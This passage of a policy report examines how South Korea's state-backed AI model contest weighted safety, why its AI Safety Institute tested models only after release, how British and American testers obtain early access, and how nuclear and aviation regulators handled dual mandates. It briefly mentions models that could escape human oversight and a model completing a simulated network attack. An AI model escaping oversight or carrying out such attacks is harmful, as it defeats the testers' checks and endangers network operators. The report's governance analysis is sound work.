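The incentive to improve was weaker still. The average team earned 87 per cent of the marks on the Korean test. If it also earned 87 per cent on safety, fixing every remaining failure would have added about 0.28 points. The ministry converted index scores to a 25-point scale, so each extra point on the index added about 0.25. An average team could gain nearly as much by raising its index score from 37 to 38 as by perfecting its safety score. This is close to the situation that worried Holmstrom and Milgrom.

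The experts may also have awarded points for safety. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, and Han and Kim mention LG's system for assuring reliability. LG also had the highest expert score, but it was only 0.75 points above the average, so even if the whole lead came from risk management, the reward was small. None of the three published expert items includes safety by name.

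The ministry's description also does not specify whether the questions in the safety field cover offensive language, private data, or help with weapons and hacking. A developer could do well on the first two without knowing whether its model poses the severe risks covered by the Seoul commitments.

### Whether the safety institute could stop a team

The published scoring for both rounds has no item for an assessment by the country's AI Safety Institute, and the only reported minimum standard is for originality. The Korean test came from the NIA, a different body. Kim writes that the expert panel worked from documents the teams submitted and a question session. An expert might have known the institute's findings and marked a team down for them, but no published rule required anyone to ask about those findings.

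Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that the institute also had no way to access the models before release. Ahn noted on 10 August, eight days before the results of the August round, that the public could already download the LG and SK Telecom models under a licence that permits commercial use. A team that failed a safety check at that stage could have lost its place and its chips, but nobody could have recalled its model.

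### Why originality got a gate and safety did not

The most obvious reason is that the project is meant to produce an original Korean model. A model with a core trained by Alibaba would defeat that purpose, but one that fails a safety test would not.

Originality is also easier to check than safety. The experts could read training logs and technical reports to see whether a team had trained its model from scratch, but no log can prove that a model is safe.

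That difference is smaller than it looks, because the originality rule was also unclear. Digital Today found that, after the second round had begun, teams were complaining that the criteria were too vague to guide development and that nobody could say how much open-source material was acceptable. By then the ministry had enforced the rule against one of the country's largest technology companies and was promising to clarify it for the next round. It could have treated a minimum safety standard the same way, starting with a crude requirement, such as publishing test results for hacking and weapons, and refining it every six months.

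Another possible defence, that the models were too weak to be dangerous, may well have been right for the January entries, but it is harder to reconcile with what the ministry said about Motif's model in August. According to Kim, the ministry called it the best from any country outside the United States and China, and on a par with the leading global companies in difficult coding and agent tasks, in which a model carries out several steps by itself. Strong coding ability makes a model more useful to attackers. Officials who use the score as evidence of national standing should also treat it as a reason to test for misuse.

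The best argument against a safety gate is that once a public test carries points, developers aim at the test, and its score stops measuring what people wanted to know. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, made a version of this argument about the international index, first in *독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는* (2026) and then in a later column. He observes that regulators, including the EU's, deliberately require evaluation without naming a benchmark for this reason. A public safety test with a pass mark would have the same problem, since a team could train its model to refuse the known questions without learning how it handles others. Keeping the questions private and changing them often would fix this, but it requires a tester with staff who can keep them secret. The argument therefore applies more to a cheap safety gate than to safety gates in general.

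The ministry also consulted the teams when it drew up the August criteria, and says none objected to the final version. Companies facing elimination have little reason to ask for another criterion they could fail, though LG might have been an exception, given its strengths.

### The criticism and the October plan

Motif formally objected, asking why its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the contest, how the experts had reached their marks, and whether users had known whose model they were trying. The ministry had initially withheld the teams' scores, saying that publication might harm the companies. It released the best and average marks two days after the result, and the full totals on 27 August, after Motif's demand. Han and Kim pointed out that 60 of the 100 points depended largely on judgement.

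Lee Seung-hyun defended the ministry's decision to shrink the 16-point index gap in its scoring, arguing that nobody knows what such a gap means in practice. He said that if the index alone had decided the result, every team would have worked only on its index score, and public money would have gone into climbing a private San Francisco company's leaderboard. He was more critical of the procedure, because the ministry defended its changing criteria as a "moving target" only after the result.

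*독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (Seo, 2026) collects advice for the third round from four academics and one executive. They wanted a wider range of benchmarks, clearer definitions of usability, a record of which version users had tested, and a future for eliminated teams. One said a Korean model should suit the country's security needs, but none asked for more points for safety. Critics pressed the ministry hard on fairness, and it gave way on disclosure within ten days. It faced no comparable pressure over the roughly two points for safety.

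After the dispute, the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether a system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense, and promised to improve it to produce "world-class models that anyone can recognize". The October plan raised the technical goal. Park Jong-jin's *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (2026) reports that the new frontier programme is to surpass the open models of the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba, while the models from the existing contest become specialised tools for particular industries. The ministry postponed the choice of two finalists from the end of 2026 to February 2027, a month before the frontier programme is due to begin. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that services built on domestic models are due in mid-December, before the finalists are chosen.

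The goal of beating two named companies makes rank more important than it was in the old contest, which had 60 points for experts and users. Lee quotes the director of an AI policy centre at Gachon University, who wanted the government to define the frontier model's purpose before starting. Bae has cited cybersecurity threats, which would give the ministry its own reason to test what the model can do in an attack. The selection rules would be the natural place to require such tests.

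### Did effort follow the points?

The economic models predict that developers will put their effort where the rewards are. In the Korean contest, the clearest support for this comes from the minimum standard for originality. Companies told Digital Today that they could not settle the direction of development until they knew the originality rule, and in August all four models met the standard. But three of the four teams had already met it in January, and the fourth was a replacement team that trained its own model, so this is thin evidence that the rule changed anyone's behaviour.

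Some evidence suggests that the index may have influenced Motif's work. The company bought a dataset related to the index, though it denied any special training to raise its score. At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis looked for signs that a team had memorised the test or tuned its model to it, and found no proof. That result counts against cheating, but it doesn't show how Motif's team chose to spend its time.

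Ahn's reading of the four technical reports suggests otherwise. The teams advertised their models' strengths in mathematics, Korean knowledge and culture, long texts and safety benchmarks they had made themselves. These are much closer to the fields of the 15-point Korean test than to those of the 25-point index, which gives its largest share, 34 per cent, to agent tasks. SK Telecom's model scored 97.1 on a mathematics competition but 9.3 on a web-browsing task where a Chinese rival, GLM-5.1, scored 29.1. If the teams had simply put their effort where the points were, agent tasks should have improved most. Agent tasks may just be harder, or the teams may have learned of the index too late to change course.

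The safety benchmarks that developers built themselves don't quite fit the pessimistic view, because building them took work that earned very few points. Customers may have wanted them, or the engineers may have cared about safety. A developer that writes its own safety test also chooses the questions, so the test is better evidence of effort than of safety.

Motif had the highest index score and the lowest mark on the test that included safety, while LG had the lowest index score and was praised for its risk management. These results are weak evidence of a trade-off between ranking high and managing risk carefully, because the test covered seven fields and only 0.7 points separated the best and worst teams on it. Motif was also a tiny company that joined late and had about 700 chips, so lack of capacity explains its low mark at least as well as incentives do.

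The prediction is about the share of staff and computing time that each team gave to safety testing before and after the ministry introduced the index, which scores and technical reports don't reveal. The Korean weights also don't show how other governments' programmes treat safety, including those in Europe. India's IndiaAI Mission and Japan's GENIAC programme, for example, support domestic developers under their own rules.

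The third round should provide better evidence, because the same three teams will take part with more chips. As of August, the ministry had not settled the criteria and planned to consult the teams again. If it adds a minimum safety standard and the teams then report much more testing, the new standard will be the most likely cause. If testing grows while safety is still worth about two points, stronger models or demanding customers would be a better explanation.

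## Who tests state-backed AI models, and whether release waits for the result

In the Korean contest, a team could neglect safety and lose very few points. That would matter less if an outside tester examined each model before release and someone could block any that failed. South Korea, Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Each body is part of a department that also promotes the domestic AI industry, and none can stop a launch.

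### One Korean model, from training to release

K-EXAONE is LG AI Research's entry in the contest. LG built the first version in five months, according to Digital Today. Lee Jin-sik, who leads the lab, told The Korea Times that his team had planned around the time and computing power available and had used only about half of its training data. The contest's schedule limited training and may have limited safety testing too, but Lee was talking only about data.

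Digital Today reports that LG's in-house AI ethics committee verified the model's safety, and that LG was also reviewing whether all its training data complied with the rules. The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) lists safety among eight headline results, alongside mathematics, coding and Korean, giving it more prominence than the ministry's scoring did. But LG chose and ran the safety test itself, and appointed the committee.

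By 11 January 2026, LG had put the weights of its K-EXAONE model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, where the model reached second place on the trending list. Anyone could therefore copy it before the ministry had finished its first round of judging.

Asia Business Daily's *LG 'K-EXAONE' Passes Second Indigenous AI Foundation Model Assessment* reports that the second version was more than three times as large. Seo's *독파모 2차전 앞두고 막판 분주* (2026) reports that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage had submitted their models by 14 July and that Motif would follow by the end of the month. From 8 to 11 August, a public panel tried the four models. According to Ahn, the ministry had picked the panel's 200 members to match the population by sex and age. LG's weights were already public by then, and the ministry announced the results on 18 August.

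Three of the four teams handed over their models at least 35 days before the result, which left time for a proper test. If they had kept the weights private until the result, a tester could have had each of the three models for a month without changing the contest's timetable. A tester would have had only about 18 days with Motif's model.

### Two accounts of what the institute tested

On 6 August the ministry told Money Today that the AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release. In November the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, told Kim Dong-won (2026) in an interview for *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* that the institute's achievements included evaluating the safety of the contest's models and taking part in assessments before Kakao and the National Assembly started using AI.

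The two accounts can both be true. The figure of 42 comes from a list that the institute published in May. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026) reports that the list covers January 2025 to April 2026, so it ends before the teams submitted their second-round models. It could include first-round models such as the original K-EXAONE, but those were public by January or soon after. The director could therefore be referring to tests of the January models, tests of the August models after their release, or both.

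The assessments for Kakao and the National Assembly took place before an organisation used an AI system, which is a different moment from the model's release. A parliament can check a chatbot before its staff log in, even if the underlying model has been on Hugging Face for months. Such a check can prevent bad answers and leaks of private data, but it comes too late to keep the weights from criminals.

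A third possibility is that the institute tested some contest models privately between May and early August and the ministry relied on an old count. This seems unlikely, because the ministry denied that any company had ever given the institute early access. The director also told Kim Dong-won in November that access to unreleased models was still a problem to solve, and that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate them.

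The institute probably tested the contest's models after their public release. None of the 42 releases on its list waited for the result.

### Why the Korean institute had to wait

Money Today reports that South Korea has no legal or institutional channel through which the government can receive a model before launch. In the spring and early summer of 2026, the ministry or the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Lee Na-yeon, the agreements cover shared test methods, Korean-language benchmarks and joint work on AI agents. They evidently didn't settle access before launch, since the director was still asking for it five months later. He wants to get it through diplomacy and new rules.

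This is a real obstacle for a foreign company, but a much weaker excuse for the contest. The ministry gives each team about 1,000 chips and can eliminate any team that breaks its conditions, as it did when Naver failed the originality rule. Without any new law, it could have required every team to give the institute its model a month before release. State backing gives a government leverage over safety that it lacks with private developers, and the ministry seems not to have used it here.

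The institute's position may help explain this. It is attached to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public research body under the same science ministry that runs the contest, so a finding that held back a team's model would have embarrassed its own ministry. *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* also includes a promotional task in Korea AISI's mission, "empowering Korean AI companies to enhance their competitiveness and expand globally".

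The director sees no conflict in this. He told Kim Dong-won that Korean evaluations should not burden companies, and that he wants other countries to recognise the results so that companies do not have to repeat similar tests abroad. If that worked, developers would have a commercial reason to submit their models. But a tester that depends on companies' invitations also has a reason to avoid offending them. There is no sign that the institute has softened a result, and the available evidence concerns only its timing.

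Lack of capacity is another possible explanation. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* lists the kinds of danger the institute considers nationally important, including help with chemical or biological weapons and models that could escape human oversight. Jung (2026), who visited the institute for *한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, describes staff testing the latest Korean and foreign models for cyber, national security and agent risks. So the institute has people who can run the relevant tests, but it has less of the equipment they need. The director said that tests of AI agents take longer and need more computing power, because a model has to work through a whole attack several times, and that the institute cannot do every evaluation itself. He has asked the government for a sealed-off facility where companies could test models safely.

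Kakao, a company outside the contest, offers a rough comparison. It released two small open models on 28 July and published their safety results three weeks later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*. Kakao tested the models on its own platform for problems such as harmful content and bias. It promised to assess future models before release.

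These models had only 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, so the delay probably did no harm, but their safety results still came out after launch, as in the contest. This looks like a common practice in Korea that the contest left unchanged. If so, state backing didn't cause the problem, although the ministry missed an easy chance to fix it.

### Britain: early access by agreement

Britain's institute is a year older than South Korea's and began as a response to fears of severe harm. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that ministers had preferred to regulate the uses of AI through existing regulators. After ChatGPT appeared, the government set up the AI Safety Institute to monitor risks but did not regulate the development of frontier models. The government elected in 2024 promised to do so but had not when the paper was written. The paper proposes a flexible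 regulator for the most advanced developers.

The institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025, according to a note in Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on severe misuse, so the change was closer to an advance than a retreat on the dangers covered by the Seoul commitments, although some people read it as a retreat from safety.

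The institute still has no power to demand access to a model or block its release. Developers give it access by agreement, and at least some do so before release. Money Today describes a test of a new OpenAI model that involved a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. A human specialist would need an estimated 20 hours to do the same. The institute had this result before the public could use the model, whereas the Korean institute lacks such results for unreleased models.

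However, the British government has no stake in OpenAI, and an unwelcome result would not have embarrassed any minister. Lumen Sovereign, which the start-up Cosine announced in June 2026 and bills as Britain's first sovereign frontier model, will be a harder case. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose secretary of state also launched the Sovereign AI fund. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cosine will train the model on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer. Eleven organisations, including BT, HSBC and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, signed memoranda of understanding to help design it.

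If the model is as capable as Cosine hopes, the institute will have to judge a product that the government has helped to build and that some of the country's largest companies want to buy. Cosine could give the institute early access voluntarily, as OpenAI did. The department could also make early access a condition of using the supercomputer, without needing the frontier AI law that successive governments have put off.

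### The United States: a test of up to 30 days

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Five companies take part in its pre-launch tests: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department also runs the government's programme for promoting exports of American AI, so it has an interest both in foreign customers trusting these models and in the models reaching them quickly.

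An executive order of June 2026, number 14409, gave the leading role in one kind of testing to the security agencies. Mingyan Liu explains how it works in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
2. A model that passes a classified threshold on this benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model".
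3. The government asks the developer for access to that model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and get the model early.

The scheme is voluntary and gives the government at most 30 days, so a company that allowed only three would comply. Even after the full 30 days, the developer could presumably launch regardless of what the testers found. The order makes a test before release more likely, but the developer still decides whether to delay.

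The order reduces one conflict of interest, because the National Security Agency (NSA), which decides which models are covered, has no exports to promote. As an intelligence agency, though, it may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Liu objects that the order concentrates power in the NSA's director, who both sets the standard and rules on whether a model meets it. Because the benchmark is secret, no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

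She proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. She accepts that this would take time and resources. The proposal would protect the tests from pressure by companies, but it would protect them less from a government that wants American models on sale, because the Defense Department would still sponsor the centres.

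The three countries' arrangements are more alike on paper than in practice:

| | South Korea | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | CAISI |
| Parent department | Science ministry, through a research institute | Science and technology department | Commerce Department |
| What the department promotes | The national model contest | The Sovereign AI fund | Exports of American AI |
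| Access before release | None as of August 2026 | By agreement with developers | By agreement with five companies |
| Power to stop a launch | None | None | None |

All three testers belong to departments that promote AI, yet two of them get early access to some models. So the Korean institute's place in such a department can't fully explain why it tests models late. It is also the youngest of the three, and the strongest developers are American and have more reason to show their models to Washington and London than to Seoul.

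But the British and American testers have access to private companies' models, so neither case shows how a department behaves when its tester might delay a model that the department paid for. Of the three, only the Korean contest comes close to that situation, and there the test did not come first.

### Leaving out open-weight models

On 4 August 2026 the White House discussed testing details with executives from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. According to Money Today, the proposal for a window of up to 30 days applied to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The participants also discussed leaving out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama.

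There is a reasonable case for testing the strongest closed models instead of every open one. The strongest closed models usually gain dangerous abilities first, so if the government tests them and warns the companies that run power grids and banks, those companies have some time to prepare before an open model catches up. Testing every open model would also use up scarce staff on systems that offer an attacker nothing new.

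The argument's weakness is that an open model is more dangerous than a closed one with the same abilities. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban an account, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Governments can also act, as the United States did with its export controls on Mythos 5. Nobody can do any of this once an open model is released, and users with some skill can train away its refusals. Testing before release therefore matters most for open models, which the proposal would leave out.

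An exemption for open models would matter even more if other governments copied it. Most sovereign models are open, so a Korean or Indian version of the American scheme with the same exemption would leave out many of the models those governments pay for.

The British and American testers have shown that they can test an open-weight model before its weights are published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) and the British institute published a joint preliminary assessment of its hacking abilities within about 11 days of the launch, and the assessment still described the weights as forthcoming. The testers didn't need secret access because Moonshot had made the model available before its weights. They had no authority over Moonshot and could not have delayed the release of the weights.

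It is a little odd that a Chinese open model gets this attention when an American one might be exempt. Rivalry may be part of the reason, because a government has a strong motive to learn what a competitor's model can do and a weaker one to look for faults in a model it hopes will be used around the world.

### Launches with a date attached

Political events can put pressure on testing only if something is released at them. Cosine announced Lumen Sovereign during London Tech Week, as the prime minister, Keir Starmer, pledged £400 million for sovereign computing. The company got publicity and the government got a British project to point to, months before there was a finished model to test or release. An early announcement can protect testing, since the sponsors have already had their publicity. It can also put pressure on testing if it creates a deadline that the company feels bound to meet.

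South Korea has set more binding dates. Yun (2026) reports in *“전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스* that the government has promised the whole population a free AI service, called "AI for everyone", by the end of 2026. The first services built on domestic models are due on 15 December. Ministers find it hard to postpone a public promise of a free national service.

For severe risks, though, the December date matters less than it seems, because criminals who want help with an attack can already download some of the models from the contest. If the chatbot gives bad medical advice or reveals private data, its operator can correct it or switch it off. The National Assembly's assessment suggests that the institute could check such a service before it opens.

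The contest required a new model every six months, which probably put more pressure on testing than any ceremony did. Teams also benefited from publicity. K-EXAONE could climb Hugging Face's trending list only because LG had published the weights. A private test by the institute would not have brought LG comparable publicity, and a month's delay would have reduced the publicity it got. This fits the prediction that rewards for rank pull effort away from testing, but LG may simply have wanted researchers to use its model, as many private developers do.

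Safety delays are hard to detect from outside, because a company has little reason to announce that its model failed a test, and a launch postponed for safety looks much like one postponed for engineering reasons. In Korea, the institute never had a model before its release, so its findings could not have delayed a launch. Any safety delay there must have come from the developers' own checks.

### Are these models too weak to need the tests?

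A sceptic could accept all of this and still think it matters very little. In January K-EXAONE scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index and ranked seventh among open-weight models, so an attacker had six better ones to choose from. In the joint test, Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks despite its size, which strengthens the objection. The Korean ministry's new programme aims to overtake Moonshot, which implies that Korean models are behind it. A month of testing on the August entries would very likely have found nothing that justified a delay.

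The sceptic is probably right about the 2026 models, but the argument gets weaker with each round. LG more than tripled the size of its model in about half a year. After the August result, all three remaining teams welcomed the goal of building frontier-grade models, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG, SKT, and Upstage Advance in IAFM Phase 2* (2026). The state will spend far more on that goal from March 2027.

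Trailing the leaders is also a poor guarantee of safety when the leaders are improving quickly. A model that is a year behind can do what the best models did a year ago. The OpenAI model in the British test could already break through an entire simulated network two times out of ten. A national model that reaches that level will be dangerous even if it ranks tenth. Its abilities may grow after release, because other people can train it further or connect it to better tools.

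Fully testing every model would still be wasteful. The American order suggests giving each model a short benchmark and reserving the long examination for those that pass a threshold. Most state-backed models would need only the benchmark. But even the benchmark has to come before the weights are public, and a tester needs practice, equipment and a right of access before the first dangerous model arrives. In November, with the frontier programme four months away, the Korean institute was still asking for equipment and a right of access.

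The ministry could solve part of the problem by having teams offer a model as an online service first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, and publish the weights a few weeks later if the institute found nothing serious. The public panel and the start-up judges could try the model during that time, and the team would still appear in the rankings. The team would lose some downloads because of the delay, but somebody could act on a bad result before the weights were published.

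## Agencies that promoted and regulated the same industry

Long before AI testing bodies existed, regulators in other industries had to decide whether to delay projects that their own governments wanted to succeed. Historians and official inquiries have examined three closely: the US Atomic Energy Commission, Japan's nuclear regulator and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At the time of the decisions described here, the two nuclear regulators had a dual mandate to promote and regulate their industry. The FAA had lost its duty to promote aviation about 20 years before the decisions described here, so its record gives some idea of how much pressure remains after a government separates the two roles.

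### The Atomic Energy Commission and the race for nuclear power

In the early 1950s the United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but its leaders feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) traces the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 mostly to the wish to keep America's lead and raise its international prestige. The act opened the field to private companies and left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for making nuclear weapons, encouraging a commercial nuclear industry, and protecting the public from that industry's hazards.

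The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power came into conflict within two years. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it burns, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), reported privately that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. In June, while AEC staff were still reviewing the application, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August.

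On 2 August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. Harold Vance, one of the three, admitted they would not ordinarily grant a permit at that stage, but said waiting might delay a very important programme. The AEC also refused to show its advisers' report to the governor of Michigan.

Walker and Wellock think the AEC saw promotion as more urgent than safety, but not more important. Officials could assume that scientists would answer the open safety questions in time, but not that companies would build reactors without government encouragement. A dual mandate can therefore bias decisions even when officials are conscientious. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model depends on safety being hard to measure. The AEC also faced a difference in timing, because refusing a permit would damage the programme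 at once, while an unanswered safety question might do no harm for years, or ever.

Congress partly remedied this in 1957 by giving the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a permanent legal basis, making its reports on licence applications public, and requiring a public hearing on every reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission disliked these changes but accepted them because they came in the same bill as the accident insurance it wanted for the industry.

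### Emergency cooling and the end of the AEC

A reactor keeps producing heat after operators shut it down, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. The AEC had relied on the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, as the last barrier. But utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a molten core might break through the containment.

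From then on, public safety depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water after a leak. The AEC had hardly tested one. It had been planning a reactor for such tests since the early 1960s, but the project kept falling behind schedule, partly because the AEC moved money from it to the fast breeder reactor, which Glenn Seaborg, then the AEC's chairman, called "a priority national goal".

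In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests. They heated a nine-inch model core electrically, let the cooling water escape and injected emergency water. High steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict what would happen in an accident. They did not prove that real systems would fail, because a real core was 12 feet long and the model differed from a power plant in other ways.

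Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, gave a task force a month to study the problem. Seaborg asked the government's budget office for more money for safety research on ordinary reactors, which he had never done before. Meanwhile the AEC kept the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities were pressing for faster licences, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor. In June 1971, before the task force had finished, the AEC published interim criteria that every plant's cooling system had to meet.

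These criteria limited the heat a reactor could generate, which would force some utilities to run their plants at lower power. But news of the tests came out, and even friendly observers complained about how the AEC had handled them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the criteria vague, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. The AEC then held public hearings, which began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half.

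The hearings were less independent than they looked. The AEC appointed its own employees as the hearing board, according to Ford and Kendall (1974), who worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists on the critics' side. The ACRS (1972) told the AEC's chairman that its advice should reach the public only in written consensus reports, which would have kept any disagreement among its members out of the hearings.

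The AEC may well have been right about most of the hardware. The hearings led to only small, though important, changes in the criteria. In 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down 20 plants or cut their power (*Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water in 1979, the emergency cooling started as designed, but operators misread the situation and reduced it to a trickle. The AEC's dual mandate did clearer damage to the research budget and to disclosure.

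Safety was only one reason for breaking up the AEC, which critics compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. After the 1973 Arab oil embargo, Nixon asked Congress for a separate agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. Under the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the Energy Research and Development Administration took over development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing. The NRC opened in January 1975.

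The NRC had final authority over safety and no reactor programme of its own to protect. But it inherited the AEC's assumption that a serious loss of coolant would begin with a large broken pipe, the scenario at issue in the cooling dispute. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a relief valve that had stuck open, the operators made the loss worse, and about half the core melted, though the containment held. The NRC then stopped granting operating licences and did not issue another for full power until August 1980. No accident like that happened under the AEC, so there is no way to know whether it would have done the same.

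### Japan: warnings that led to no instructions

Japan kept the two roles together for longer. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down.

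The Japanese parliament set up its first independent commission, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC). Its ten members, who included a seismologist, two lawyers and a journalist, held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

NAIIC concluded that TEPCO and its regulator, NISA, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, including the back-up supply for the cooling systems. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but never gave it specific instructions to do so. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers, working from a government earthquake forecast, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the question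 and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO told NISA about the calculation on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of similar height struck.

NISA's place in the ministry can't explain all of this. NAIIC found that Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry, had told operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, and had then asked them to write the justification. NAIIC called the relationship between regulators and companies "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulators had come to serve the industry they oversaw. It partly blamed the regulators' lack of expertise, which left them dependent on what the companies told them.

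Some of the criticism of TEPCO benefits from hindsight. Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* reported the commission's view that the accident could and should have been avoided. But in 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence because it was not convinced that they could have foreseen such a large tsunami. The court's doubt concerns the forecast and the 2008 calculation, and it does not excuse NISA, which knew that the plant could not cope with a tsunami at site level, however likely or unlikely one was.

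In September 2012 Japan abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the Environment Ministry. Its stricter standards of 2013 also apply to existing plants, so operators need its approval before they can restart a reactor. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because the operator could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. The refusal is better evidence of the authority's independence than its formal structure, though the authority also works with stricter rules and a much warier public than its predecessors did.

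A separate regulator still has to choose how to regulate. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) distinguishes two approaches. Under "homework style" regulation, the authority sets tasks and treats an operator that passes them as safe. Under the "objective-driven" approach, which the report associates with the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the authority sets an aim, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and lets the operator decide how to meet it. Under homework-style regulation, an operator can pass without considering dangers that the tasks don't cover.

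### The FAA and the 737 MAX

Until 1996 the FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate its safety. In May of that year a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and Congress removed the duty to promote aviation a few months later. So when the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, it no longer had a formal duty to promote the industry.

Boeing was in a hurry to compete with the A320neo, which its European rival Airbus launched in December 2010 with new engines expected to use up to 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing's head of commercial aircraft wanted to design a new airliner and saw little sense in fitting new engines to the 737, which dated from the 1960s. In the spring of 2011, the head of American Airlines warned Boeing that his company was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines.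 Developing it was estimated to cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. This history comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

The FAA may delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, who act on its behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people, some two dozen of them engineers, oversaw about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives" at Boeing. The FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

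One of the delegated tasks was a piece of software called MCAS. The larger engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions, and MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor, although the plane had two. The House Transportation Committee traced how information about it got lost:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
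- In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". One of the authorized representatives concurred.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS malfunction. Boeing kept the single sensor.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the plane at low speed. Hours later, the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the change. FAA test pilots did know, but did not tell their colleagues.

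In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two MAX flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The pilots could not regain control, and all 346 people on board died.

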